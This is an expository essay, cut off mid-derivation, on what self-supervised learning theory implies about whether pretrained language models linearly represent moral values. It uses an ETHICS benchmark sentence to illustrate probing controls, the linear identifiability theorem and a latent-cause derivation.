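# What self-supervised learning theory says about which values a pretrained model represents

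## What it means for a pretrained model to represent a value

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting the network until it predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) well. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the token that actually comes next in the text. This is self-supervised learning, which *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) describes as supervised learning with labels that an algorithm generates. Nobody tells the network during this stage what people want or disapprove of, but human writing is full of both, and a network that predicts it well may end up encoding them. Several families of theorems bear on whether it must, and in what form.

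The example throughout is the sentence "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat." It comes from ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 everyday scenarios. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built it to test what language models know about common moral judgments (*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, 2020).

### How a model turns text into a prediction

Suppose the text so far is "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired". The model has to spread its probability over every token that might follow. Most language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, do this with the softmax formula:

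p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. The representation f(x) is a vector, a list of M numbers that the network computes from the text. The unembedding g(y) is another list of M numbers, and the model stores one such list for each token in its vocabulary. The token's score is the dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all possible tokens y′ makes the probabilities add up to one. If "meat" scores 5 and "milk" scores 3, the model makes "meat" e² (about 7.4) times as likely as "milk". Training adjusts f and g together so that the tokens people wrote get high probability.

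The function f can be as complex as a deep network allows, but the step from f(x) to the scores is linear. Most of what the theorems prove depends on that linearity.

A network computes f(x) in layers, each of which revises the vectors from the layer below. The numbers at any layer are its activations. The softmax formula uses only the last layer's vector. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that theory starting from this formula therefore covers only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. This mismatch has no settled explanation, and it complicates every comparison between theorem and experiment.

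A model fresh from this training is called a pretrained model, or base model. The chatbots that most people use are post-trained, meaning that developers have trained them further. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses "base" for models that have had no instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or reinforcement learning on outcomes. Given the dog sentence, a base model continues the story, or the forum thread that the sentence seems to open, while a chatbot replies, probably with advice to call a vet. Base models also answer ETHICS questions worse than their chat versions when simply asked. A poor answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the information, however, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports linearly separable moral categories in base models.

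### Three things that "the model's values" can mean

The ETHICS label for a sentence like the one about the dog records whether the narrator clearly should not have done what the sentence describes, by commonsense moral judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues paid workers to write pairs of short, similarly worded scenarios, one clearly wrong and one not. Five other workers judged each scenario, and it stayed in the dataset only if at least four agreed. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. The majority judgment of annotators in India matched 93.9% of the test set labels, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings.

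So a model that predicts the label has a concept of what people value, or at least of what these annotators condemn. Hendrycks and colleagues present the task as a test of normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what should be rather than what is. That seems to overstate what it tests, because the label records what annotators judged, and a forecaster who didn't care about right and wrong could still predict every label correctly.

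A model can also estimate what a given speaker values. The narrator who fed the dog may be mortified and write next, "I never checked the date and I feel sick about it," or may have hated the barking for years and write, "Maybe now it will shut up." A good predictor has to weigh these possibilities and update their probabilities as the text goes on. If the narrator turns out to be gloating, the model's estimate of the narrator's values shifts toward cruelty, while its concept of public opinion doesn't change.

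A model's values can also mean the preferences that guide its own choices. A model might be offered two tasks, such as helping the narrator write an apology and helping to hide more expired meat in the dog's dinner, to see which it does. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) collected many such pairwise choices and fitted a number to each task, called its revealed utility, so that the numbers best predicted the choices. The paper also distinguishes evaluative representations, which encode how favourable something is to the model in its current context (an ice cream is good), from descriptive ones (the ice cream is cold). By that standard, "most people would call this wrong" is a descriptive fact about the dog sentence, just as "this is about a dog" is.

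Choices also depend on the persona, the character whose words the model is producing. In Gilg and colleagues' view, post-training makes a helpful assistant the default persona. A base model has no comparable default. It will continue a vet's advice column or a poisoner's diary, whichever the text so far resembles, so it isn't obvious whose preferences a researcher would be measuring.

### Four grades of representation

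Like "values", "represents" can mean several things. In its weakest sense, it means that some function, however complicated, could recover the information from the activations. The raw sentence already meets this standard, since its words contain whatever a reader needs to judge the act. A theorem that established only this would therefore establish almost nothing about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough classifier with enough data can learn any task from it.

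A stronger grade of representation requires the information to be linearly accessible, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant recovers it. The usual test is a linear probe. Researchers run many labelled sentences through the model and record the activation vector h for each. Without changing the model, they fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. They then test the probe on new sentences.

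Information can be present without being accessible in this way. For example, a household might have two rules about meat: never give a dog expired meat, and never throw good meat away. Let a be 1 if the meat is expired and 0 if it is fresh, and let b be 1 if the meat goes in the bin and 0 if it goes to the dog.

| | To the dog (b = 0) | In the bin (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh (a = 0) | fine | wrong |
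| Expired (a = 1) | wrong | fine |

An act is wrong when exactly one of a and b equals 1, which is the exclusive or (XOR) function. Suppose the activations consist of just the two numbers a and b. A linear rule would be a score ua + vb + c that is positive for wrong acts and zero or negative for fine ones. The two wrong acts require u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, which add to u + v + 2c > 0. The two fine acts require c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, which add to u + v + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no linear rule gets all four cases right, and the best gets three. If the network also computes the product ab as a third coordinate, then a + b − 2ab is a linear score in the three coordinates that equals 1 for every wrong act and 0 for every fine one. A linear rule then works, even though ab adds no information beyond what a and b already contain.

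Lee and colleagues describe linear probes of OthelloGPT, a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. But probes for whether a disc was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, reached 99%. The network encoded ownership linearly, and colour was hard for a linear probe to read because it is an XOR of whose disc it is and which colour is to move. A researcher studying moral concepts runs the same risk, and may probe for "wrong" when the network encodes the relevant information in terms of other concepts.

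The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks favour the readable layout. Its popular form is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. This is false as a claim about all features, because experimenters have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the claim covers only some features, it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can exclude any counterexample. Another version starts from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and separates the questions of whether such pairs share a subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. Lee and colleagues propose a form that an experiment can refute. For a given model, layer, feature, distribution of texts and error tolerance, the claim is that some linear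 rule predicts the feature within that tolerance on average. They treat whether the model uses the result as a separate question.

The next grade of representation requires that the model use the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out a similar division from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who requires both that activations bear information about a property and that the system use this information to perform its task. Amnesic probing tests for use by removing the information a probe found and checking whether behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), such experiments found that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information matters to the task. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example. On trials where the model had output the wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer still identified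 the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The model may have given the right candidate some probability, so the information may not have been entirely unused, but it did not decide the answer.

In a steering test, researchers add a vector to the model's activations while it runs and compare the output with that of an ordinary run, or of a run with a random vector of the same size added. If adding a "wrongness" vector to the dog sentence makes the next lines more remorseful, the vector causally affects the text, but this does not show that the model relies on that direction in an ordinary run.

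A model can use a value without reaching the last grade, where the value governs what the model does. To write the poisoner's diary convincingly, a model has to use the information that people condemn poisoning dogs, because that is why the diarist is furtive, but using it doesn't make the plot any kinder. For a value to govern, the model must pick the options that rank higher on it and change its picks when the ranking changes. The closest thing to a test is the set of conditions that Gilg and colleagues impose on their "preference vector". The vector should predict choices across tasks and contexts, shift when the model's preferences shift, and alter choices when they steer with it. Their steering test concerns choices between pairs of tasks, and showing that a value governs a long course of action would take more evidence.

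### Why probe accuracy needs controls

Probing became popular between about 2016 and 2019. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that this period produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but they warn that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from its presence. Suppose a probe on some model sorts ETHICS sentences into wrong and not wrong with 90% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from what the probe learned in its own training rather than from what the model represents.

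Hewitt and Liang measured this part by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural network scored 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%, so most of the neural network's success on tagging could be memorisation. This is the main argument for keeping probes linear, although 71.2% on a meaningless task suggests that linear probes memorise too. The method needs adapting for moral scenarios because whole sentences, unlike words, mostly do not recur. The random labels have to attach to something that does, such as the animal or the object in the scenario.

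Another control runs the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. The network's activations still carry some information about the input words, and a probe may learn from that alone that "expired" tends to go with "wrong". Only accuracy above this baseline could be due to pretraining. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes were run on an untrained network, so the random-label score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

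A probe meant to detect a model's own preferences might predict that the model will choose the apology over the poisoned dinner just from what each task is about. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a matching probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector summarising its content. The probes on the language models predicted choices better than this baseline did. Because the encoder is itself a trained network and may contain plenty of information about human values, this result is evidence about the language models' own preferences but doesn't show how much they know about other people's.

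None of these controls catches a probe that accurately measures the wrong thing. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this by comparing two scores. Let T be 1 if an act is wrong and 0 if not, and let N be 1 if the text mentions something disgusting and 0 if not. The first score is T, and the second is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. On the second score, every wrong act scores at least 1 and every other act scores at most α, so both scores rank all the wrong acts above all the rest and are perfect by the usual measure. But the second score also depends on disgust, so it changes when the expired meat in the text is replaced with cheap meat, while the first does not.

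The effect is large in practice. Klein trained probes for the quality of service in restaurant reviews, using data in which good service usually went with good food. Rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between bad and good service, across probes of statistically equivalent accuracy on one Qwen model. Training on data without the correlation made the shift much smaller. The paired scenarios in ETHICS offer some protection, because a probe can't use words that appear in both the wrong version and the harmless version to tell them apart.

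*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researchers looked. For example, a linear probe would miss the household's rule about meat even though two coordinates encode it.

### The question for the theorems

With these distinctions, the question becomes which of the four grades any theorem guarantees, for which of the three kinds of value, and on what assumptions. The softmax formula contains texts, tokens and probabilities but no term for approval or choice, so a theorem about values has to introduce them separately. Some theorems assume a hidden variable, such as the narrator's intention, that influences which words appear. Others, including the results in *All or None* (2024), define linear properties using only f and g. Either approach could in principle establish linear access to what people condemn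 or to what a narrator wants. It is much harder to see how a theorem about prediction could do the same for the preferences that govern a model's own choices, since such a theorem assumes only that the model predicts text.

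## Why models with the same predictions share their representations

Suppose two laboratories train language models on the same text, and both models assign identical probabilities to every next token. A linear probe can detect moral condemnation from the first model's representation. Whether such a probe must also exist for the second model depends on how much of a model's representation its predictions determine. Statisticians call this a question of identifiability.

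### What data can fix

Each choice of a statistical model's parameters θ gives a probability distribution over possible data. The model is identifiable if two different choices never give the same distribution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a coin. If θ is the probability of heads, θ can be learned from an endless series of tosses. But suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever z is at least 0. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. No estimation method can tell these two cases apart, even with unlimited data.

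The ratio is still identifiable, so statisticians often settle for identifiability up to an equivalence class. This means that the data determine the parameters except for a stated kind of change, which here is multiplying μ and σ by the same number.

Hidden causes are harder to pin down. Suppose every post on a forum has two hidden properties, the narrator's hostility s₁ and carelessness s₂, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

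t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

The blends t₁ and t₂ are also independent and normal with variance 1, because the joint density of s₁ and s₂ depends only on s₁² + s₂², which equals t₁² + t₂². They explain any observations as well as hostility and carelessness do, once we adjust the rule that connects them to the observations. A researcher who recovered t₁ and named it "hostility" would see no sign of the mistake in the data. This is the factor rotation problem, which has troubled factor analysts for decades.

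If the hidden variables are independent but not normal, and the observations are linear mixtures of them, the rotational symmetry breaks. Independent component analysis (ICA) can then recover the variables up to scale and order. But writing is far from a linear mixture of its causes. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that when the mixing can be nonlinear and there are no limits on the mixing functions, there are always infinitely many solutions.

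For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but each person's weight can be replaced by its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile has the same uniform distribution at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together determine weight. If independence were enough to identify the hidden causes, height would be one of them. The same procedure starting from weight would make weight a hidden cause instead. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an "absurd case", since any observed variable could pass as an independent component. Requiring non-normal variables doesn't help, because a nonlinear rescaling can give a variable any distribution.

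*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for disentanglement, the attempt to learn representations in which each coordinate tracks one factor of variation. Any set of two or more independent hidden variables with a density can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one but the joint distribution stays the same. One way is to convert each variable to a standard normal, rotate them together, and convert back. A method that sees only the observations can't distinguish the original variables from the scrambled ones, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of the two sets.

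Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. All six methods were variants of one kind of network, the variational autoencoder, so the experiments are narrower than the theorem. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit, but they argue that it can't be done without such structure.

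### How a prediction target helps

A second observed variable, such as the forum a post comes from, can provide structure. Suppose that hostility and carelessness both have variance 1 in the forum above, and that in a second forum, devoted to quarrels between neighbours, carelessness has the same variance but hostility has variance 4. The blends t₁ and t₂ are still uncorrelated in the first forum. In the second, their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 and each has variance 2.5, so their correlation is −0.6. If the hidden variables must be independent within each forum, this correlation rules out the blends. The only linear combinations that meet the requirement are hostility and carelessness themselves, up to scale and order.

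The forum's name is an auxiliary variable, an observed label that changes the distribution of the hidden variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues review results in which such labels, or the order of observations in time, make even nonlinear ICA identifiable. The label must take enough values and change the hidden variables in enough different ways. The contrastive method in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* trains a network to tell real pairs of observation and label from pairs with shuffled labels. According to Roeder and colleagues, one of the paper's theorems shows that the network's features then match the true hidden variables up to an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The theorem assumes that the mapping between hidden and observed variables is invertible and that the network can approximate any function.

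A language model has a label of this sort at every position, because the next token is already in the text. Roeder and colleagues use this fact but assume no hidden variables, and ask only whether two models with the same predictions have the same representations. This makes their proof much shorter, but leaves open what the representations correspond to.

### The linear identifiability theorem

The theorem is about the two functions in the softmax formula, the representation f and the unembedding g, rather than the network's weights, because predictions don't determine the weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes.

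Even these functions aren't completely fixed. Doubling every f(x) and halving every g(y) leaves each dot product the same. More generally, a matching change to g can undo any invertible matrix applied to f. Adding the same vector c to every unembedding also leaves the predictions unchanged, because it adds f(x)·c to every score for a given text, and the softmax cancels it. The theorem shows that, under one condition, these are the only kinds of change that preserve the predictions.

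The diversity condition requires the vectors d(y) = g(y) − g(y₀) to span the whole M-dimensional space, where d(y) is the difference between a token's unembedding and that of an arbitrary pivot token y₀. The vectors f(x) must span the space too. For the vectors d(y) to span it, the vocabulary needs at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model has M = 768, so it needs at least 769 tokens, and it has about 50,000.

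Now take two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), with the same M and the same predictions, and suppose the first satisfies the diversity condition. The proof begins with probability ratios. In the ratio p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x) the denominators of the softmax formula cancel, so

log [p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·g(y) − f(x)·g(y₀) = f(x)·d(y).

The log-ratio is linear in f(x). Since the two models agree on every probability, they agree on every ratio:

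f(x)·d(y) = f′(x)·d′(y) for every text x and token y.

Next, choose M tokens whose vectors d(y) are linearly independent, which the diversity condition allows. Let L be the M × M matrix with these vectors as its columns, and let L′ be the matrix for the same tokens in the second model. Stacking the M equations gives

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).

The columns of L are independent, so L is invertible, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ gives

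f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

A depends only on the unembeddings, so the same matrix works for every text. It is also invertible, because the vectors f(x) span all M dimensions and a non-invertible matrix could only produce vectors that span fewer.

Substituting A f′(x) for f(x) in the equation for the ratios shows how the unembeddings are related. It gives f′(x)·Aᵀd(y) = f′(x)·d′(y) for every text. The vectors f′(x) also span the space, so d′(y) = Aᵀd(y). Roeder and colleagues state this result for the unembeddings themselves, which is slightly too strong, since adding the same vector to all of them doesn't change any prediction. Later versions, including the one in *All or None*, state it for the differences between unembeddings.

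Roeder and colleagues also required both L and L′ to be invertible. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) requires only one model to satisfy the condition. It also notes that the two networks can have different architectures and numbers of layers, because the proof doesn't depend on how a network computes f.

The impossibility results apply when a flexible function maps hidden variables to data. That function can undo a nonlinear scrambling of the variables, so the scrambling can't be detected from the data. The theorem avoids this problem because a language model computes its scores from f(x) with only a dot product, which can't undo a nonlinear scrambling.

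### An example with three tokens

Let M = 2, and let the vocabulary be "fine", "wrong" and "funny", with "fine" as the pivot. The first model's unembeddings are (0, 0) for "fine", (1, 0) for "wrong" and (0, 1) for "funny". The second model's are (1, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 2), so subtracting the pivot's unembedding gives (2, 1) for "wrong" and (1, 1) for "funny". Each text below ends with "That was", and each model predicts the next word.

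| Text | f(x) | f′(x) | Log-ratio, wrong to fine | Log-ratio, funny to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat. | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| I fed my neighbor's dog the fresh meat. | (−1, 1) | (−2, 3) | −1 | 1 |
| I told my neighbor's dog a joke. | (−2, 3) | (−5, 8) | −2 | 3 |

For the expired meat, the first model's scores are 0 for "fine", 2 for "wrong" and 1 for "funny". The second model's scores are 1, 3 and 2. Both models give "fine" a probability of about 9%, "wrong" about 67% and "funny" about 24%.

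The matrix A from the proof converts the second model's representations into the first's, even though the two sets look unrelated. Here L is the identity matrix, so A = L′ᵀ, whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Applying A to the second model's vector for the joke, (−5, 8), gives (2·(−5) + 8, −5 + 8) = (−2, 3), which is the first model's vector. The same is true of the other two texts, and would be true of any further text on which the models agreed.

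Every linear probe on one model also has a counterpart on the other that gives the same output on every text. For example, in the first model, the weights w = (1, 0) select the first coordinate, which is positive only for the expired meat. In the second model, the weights Aᵀw = (2, 1) give the same outputs for the three texts, namely 2, −1 and −2. This works for any probe because w·f(x) + b = (Aᵀw)·f′(x) + b. The best linear accuracy on any labelled set of texts is therefore the same for both models.

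Models with the same predictions can have different angles and lengths in their representations. The directions for "wrong" and "funny" are perpendicular in the first model and about 18 degrees apart in the second. A researcher who concluded from a small angle between the "cruelty" and "dishonesty" directions that a model treats the two as nearly the same vice would be relying on an angle that the predictions don't determine. The predictions also don't determine what a single coordinate means.

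Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks come to this ideal. They measured linear similarity with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors agree most closely. In a small simulation with 18 classes and M = 2, two networks with different random starting weights reached a nearly exact linear relation after about 4,000 training steps. On photographs, similarity rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. For language, they ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2. The models' last layers, the only ones the theorem covers, were more alike than any of the three earlier layers compared. This result is encouraging, but it isn't strictly a test of the theorem, because the four models make different predictions and have representations of different sizes.

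### When part of the representation is free

*All or None* gives an example where the diversity condition fails. M is again 2, and the three tokens have unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). With the first as the pivot, the differences are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which span only one dimension. The first coordinate of f(x) adds the same amount to all three scores, so it can take any value without affecting the predictions. The second model adds a cosine wave to this coordinate and still makes the same predictions as the first.

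That coordinate could also hold a moral judgment. One model might store 1 there for acts that people condemn and 0 for everything else, while another stores the length of the sentence, and their predictions would be identical. A linear probe would detect condemnation perfectly in the first model but might fail to detect it at all in the second.

The main theorem in *All or None* separates the part of the representation that predictions fix from the part that they leave free. Let F be the space that the vectors f(x) span, and G the space that the differences d(y) span. Let U be the projection of G onto F, and V the projection of F onto G. Only the parts of the vectors in these spaces affect a prediction:

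f(x)·d(y) = (P_U f(x))·(P_V d(y)),

where P_U and P_V are the orthogonal projections onto U and V. The theorem is that two models make the same predictions exactly when their projected representations, and their projected unembedding differences, are related by invertible linear maps that preserve these dot products. Whatever lies outside U and V can differ in any way at all. The two models don't even need the same M. In the example, a one-dimensional model that keeps only the second coordinate of f(x), with unembeddings 0, 1 and −1, gives the same probabilities.

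The proof starts with the same log-ratios. Without diversity, the stacked matrix of differences may have no inverse, so the proof uses a pseudo-inverse, which recovers only the projected part of f(x). Comparing ranks in both directions then shows that the projected spaces have equal dimension.

*All or None* calls the number of dimensions in U the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank of a table with a row for every text, a column for every token except the pivot, and the log-ratio to the pivot in each cell. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. The table contains only predictions, so two models with the same predictions have the same effective complexity. It is 2 in the dog example and 1 in the example from *All or None*, because there one column is the negative of the other.

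The number of possible answers limits the rank. For example, a network trained only to label sentences "wrong" or "not wrong" has one column in its table, so its predictions fix only one direction, even if its last layer has 768 dimensions. Anything else a probe might find in that layer could be absent from another network with the same outputs. Next-token prediction can fix hundreds of directions because there are so many tokens to distinguish.

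Whether the free part is large in real language models is an empirical question. Roeder and colleagues argue that randomly chosen initial weights satisfy the diversity condition with probability one. If so, the condition is unlikely to fail exactly, but some directions may still barely affect the predictions after training. *All or None* draws indirect evidence from plots that researchers often make of the directions in which representations vary most. These plots repeatedly show parallel differences between related words. Large distortions in the free part would dominate the plots and hide this pattern, so the distortions are probably small in those models. Something other than the predictions, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, may be keeping them small.

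### What follows for values

Suppose a concept such as "most people would condemn this" is exactly linear in one ideal model, meaning that some weighted sum of the entries of f(x), plus a constant, gives the right answer for every text. Then it is linear in every ideal model of the same text, provided that the weights lie in the part of the representation that the predictions determine. Under the diversity condition, they always do. The same reasoning applies to a particular narrator's cruelty or remorse. *All or None* extends the argument to questions that a model could answer about a text.

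"Ideal" here means that both models reproduce the distribution of the text exactly. *All or None* questions whether this is possible. A fixed M limits which distributions a model can express, and softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, although some sequences of tokens presumably never occur in human writing. The models must also share a vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues note that independently trained models almost never match exactly, and coming close to the best possible loss isn't always enough. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) shows that a model that fills in masked words can have a nearly perfect loss and still make large errors about how common different kinds of text are.

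The theorem also doesn't establish that any particular moral concept is linear. It implies that a concept is linear either in all equivalent models or in none of them. For example, four texts might have the log-ratio pairs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a concept might apply when exactly one of the two numbers is positive. This has the same structure as the household's rule about meat, so no linear rule gets all four texts right. An invertible linear map to a second model can't help, because any linear rule that worked there could be converted into one that worked on the first.

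Some quantities are linear in the representation f(x) in any model of this form, trained or not. One example is the log-ratio of the probabilities of "wrong" and "fine" as the next token, which equals f(x)·(g(wrong) − g(fine)). But this ratio describes a next-word prediction, which is a moral verdict only if the text has just asked for one. After "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat." the next word is more likely to be "I" or "He" than a judgment. We need a further assumption to get the answer to a moral question from the representation of the sentence alone.

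If a prompt offers tasks A and B and ends with "I choose", the log-ratio of the two letters' probabilities is also linear in the last layer's vector. In a base model, this log-ratio predicts what the speaker in the text will choose. It would be linear even if the model had no stable preferences, so linearity in that layer is not evidence that a value governs the model's behaviour. The theorem also does not show that a base model shares its representations with the chatbot developers make from it, because post-training changes the predictions.

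Finally, the theorem compares models only with each other, not with the world. If two ideal models are trained on a forum whose members cheer whenever somebody poisons a barking dog, both will match the forum's text and their representations will agree up to a linear map. That agreement is no evidence about what anyone outside the forum condemns. Roeder and colleagues warn that models of this kind may learn biased representations that are "fixed" for a given dataset and task. They also hope that identifiable learning could produce representations that the wider community agrees reflect its values. Because the theorem takes the text as given, the community's agreement would have to come from the choice of text.

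## When hidden causes of text appear in the representation

Two models that make the same predictions share a representation up to a linear map, but this doesn't determine what the representation contains. Other theorems assume that text has hidden causes, such as the remorse of the narrator who fed the dog, and relate the representation to those causes.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, argue that a language model's representation is approximately a linear function of the log posteriors of the hidden causes, which are the logarithms of the probabilities a perfect reader would give to each possible cause after reading the text so far. If the formula held, a linear probe could read from f(x) how likely the narrator is to be sorry. The algebra is short and mostly correct, but the conditions meant to make the approximation accurate help much less than they seem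 to.

### The derivation

Let c stand for all the hidden causes together: whether the narrator approves of the act, what language the text is in, what it is about, and so on. Each cause has a finite number of values, and N is the number of possible combinations. A combination c occurs with probability p(c), and then generates both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) p(x | c) p(y | c).

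The model assumes that once the hidden causes c are known, the text so far gives no further help in predicting the next token. This is a strong assumption, because c must include everything that makes "meat" likely after "expired". The model places few other restrictions on the causes, which can depend on each other in any pattern and need not be apparent from the text. Liu and colleagues give the example of a speaker's intent, which may shape a sentence without being evident in its wording.

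The probability of c and y together, given x, factors in two ways: as p(c | x) p(y | c), and as p(y | x) p(c | x, y). Equating the two and taking logarithms gives, for every c,

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

The left side doesn't contain c, so averaging over c leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues average with the weights p(c | y), which describe the causes behind the token y for a reader who has seen nothing else:

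log p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | y) log p(c | x) + b(y) − h(y, x).

Here b(y) is the average of log p(y | c), which doesn't depend on the text so far, and h(y, x) is the average of log p(c | x, y), which does. Subtracting the same equation for a pivot token y₀ turns the left side into a log-ratio. For a model that predicts perfectly, this log-ratio equals f(x)·d(y), where d(y) is again the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings:

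f(x)·d(y) = Σ_c [p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)] log p(c | x) + [b(y) − b(y₀)] − [h(y, x) − h(y₀, x)].

As in the proof of linear identifiability, the diversity condition supplies M tokens whose vectors d(y) form an invertible matrix L. Let P be the M × N matrix with entries p(c | y) − p(c | y₀) for the same tokens. Stacking the M equations and multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives

f(x) = Aλ(x) + b − r(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹P.

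The vector λ(x) lists the N log posteriors log p(c | x), b is a constant vector, and r(x) collects the h terms, multiplied by the same inverse. Everything so far is exact, as long as none of the probabilities is zero. But we can't yet conclude much from the equation, because r(x) changes with the text and could be as large as the linear term.

Liu and colleagues add two conditions to make the remainder small. Both concern a limit in which the text and the next token almost settle the hidden causes. Let ε be the probability that the causes differ from the most probable combination, so that ε = 1 − max_c p(c | x, y). The total-variation condition is

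½ Σ_c |p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)| = o(1/|log ε|).

The left side is the total-variation distance between the causes that the two tokens suggest on their own. It is 0 if they suggest the same causes with the same probabilities and 1 if they never have a cause in common. The condition requires this distance to shrink so fast that its product with |log ε| goes to zero. The coverage condition is

|log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x, y₀)| ≤ δ for every c, with δ going to zero.

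In words, replacing one token with the other after the same text should hardly change a reader's beliefs about the causes, including the improbable ones. The two conditions limit the remainder for each token to roughly 2·TV·|log ε| + δ, where TV is the total-variation distance. Liu and colleagues find this plausible because a token usually reflects only a few concepts and each concept can produce many tokens, but they acknowledge that the total-variation condition is hard to verify in practice.

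### A speaker who approves or disapproves

A small invented example, which isn't from the paper, shows what the conditions do. A speaker approves or disapproves of an act, each with prior probability 0.5, and the next word is either "good" or "bad". Speakers who approve write "good" with probability 0.6, and speakers who disapprove write it with probability 0.4. If the text so far gives approval a posterior probability of p, the true log-ratio between the two words is

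log [(0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)) / (0.4p + 0.6(1 − p))].

By Bayes' rule, approval is 60% likely given the word "good" alone and 40% likely given "bad" alone. The linear term is therefore 0.2 log [p/(1 − p)], and the constants cancel.

| Posterior probability of approval | True log-ratio, "good" to "bad" | Linear term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

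Both columns are zero at a posterior of 0.5 and rise with the posterior, so a linear probe that only has to identify the more likely attitude makes no mistakes. But the linear formula gets the scale wrong. However sure a reader becomes that the speaker approves, "good" is never more than 1.5 times as likely as "bad", so the true log-ratio levels off at log 1.5, about 0.41, while the linear term grows without limit. A researcher who used the formula to infer the probability of approval from the model's log-ratio would get 0.88 when it was really 0.99.

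Diversity holds in this example because one dimension is enough for two words. The total-variation condition fails because the distance stays at 0.2 while |log ε| grows as the text becomes more decisive. Coverage also fails. At a posterior of 0.99, changing the next word from "good" to "bad" changes the log probability of disapproval by 0.80, and this change approaches 0.81 instead of 0 as the posterior approaches 1.

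Weaker clues would satisfy the conditions better. If the probabilities of "good" are 0.51 and 0.49, the total-variation distance falls to 0.02, and the remainder at a posterior of 0.99 falls from 0.52 to 0.05. But the remainder shrinks only because the other terms do too. The true log-ratio falls to 0.039, while the linear term is 0.092, so the formula is still wrong by a factor of more than two.

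The same thing happens in general. Bayes' rule gives

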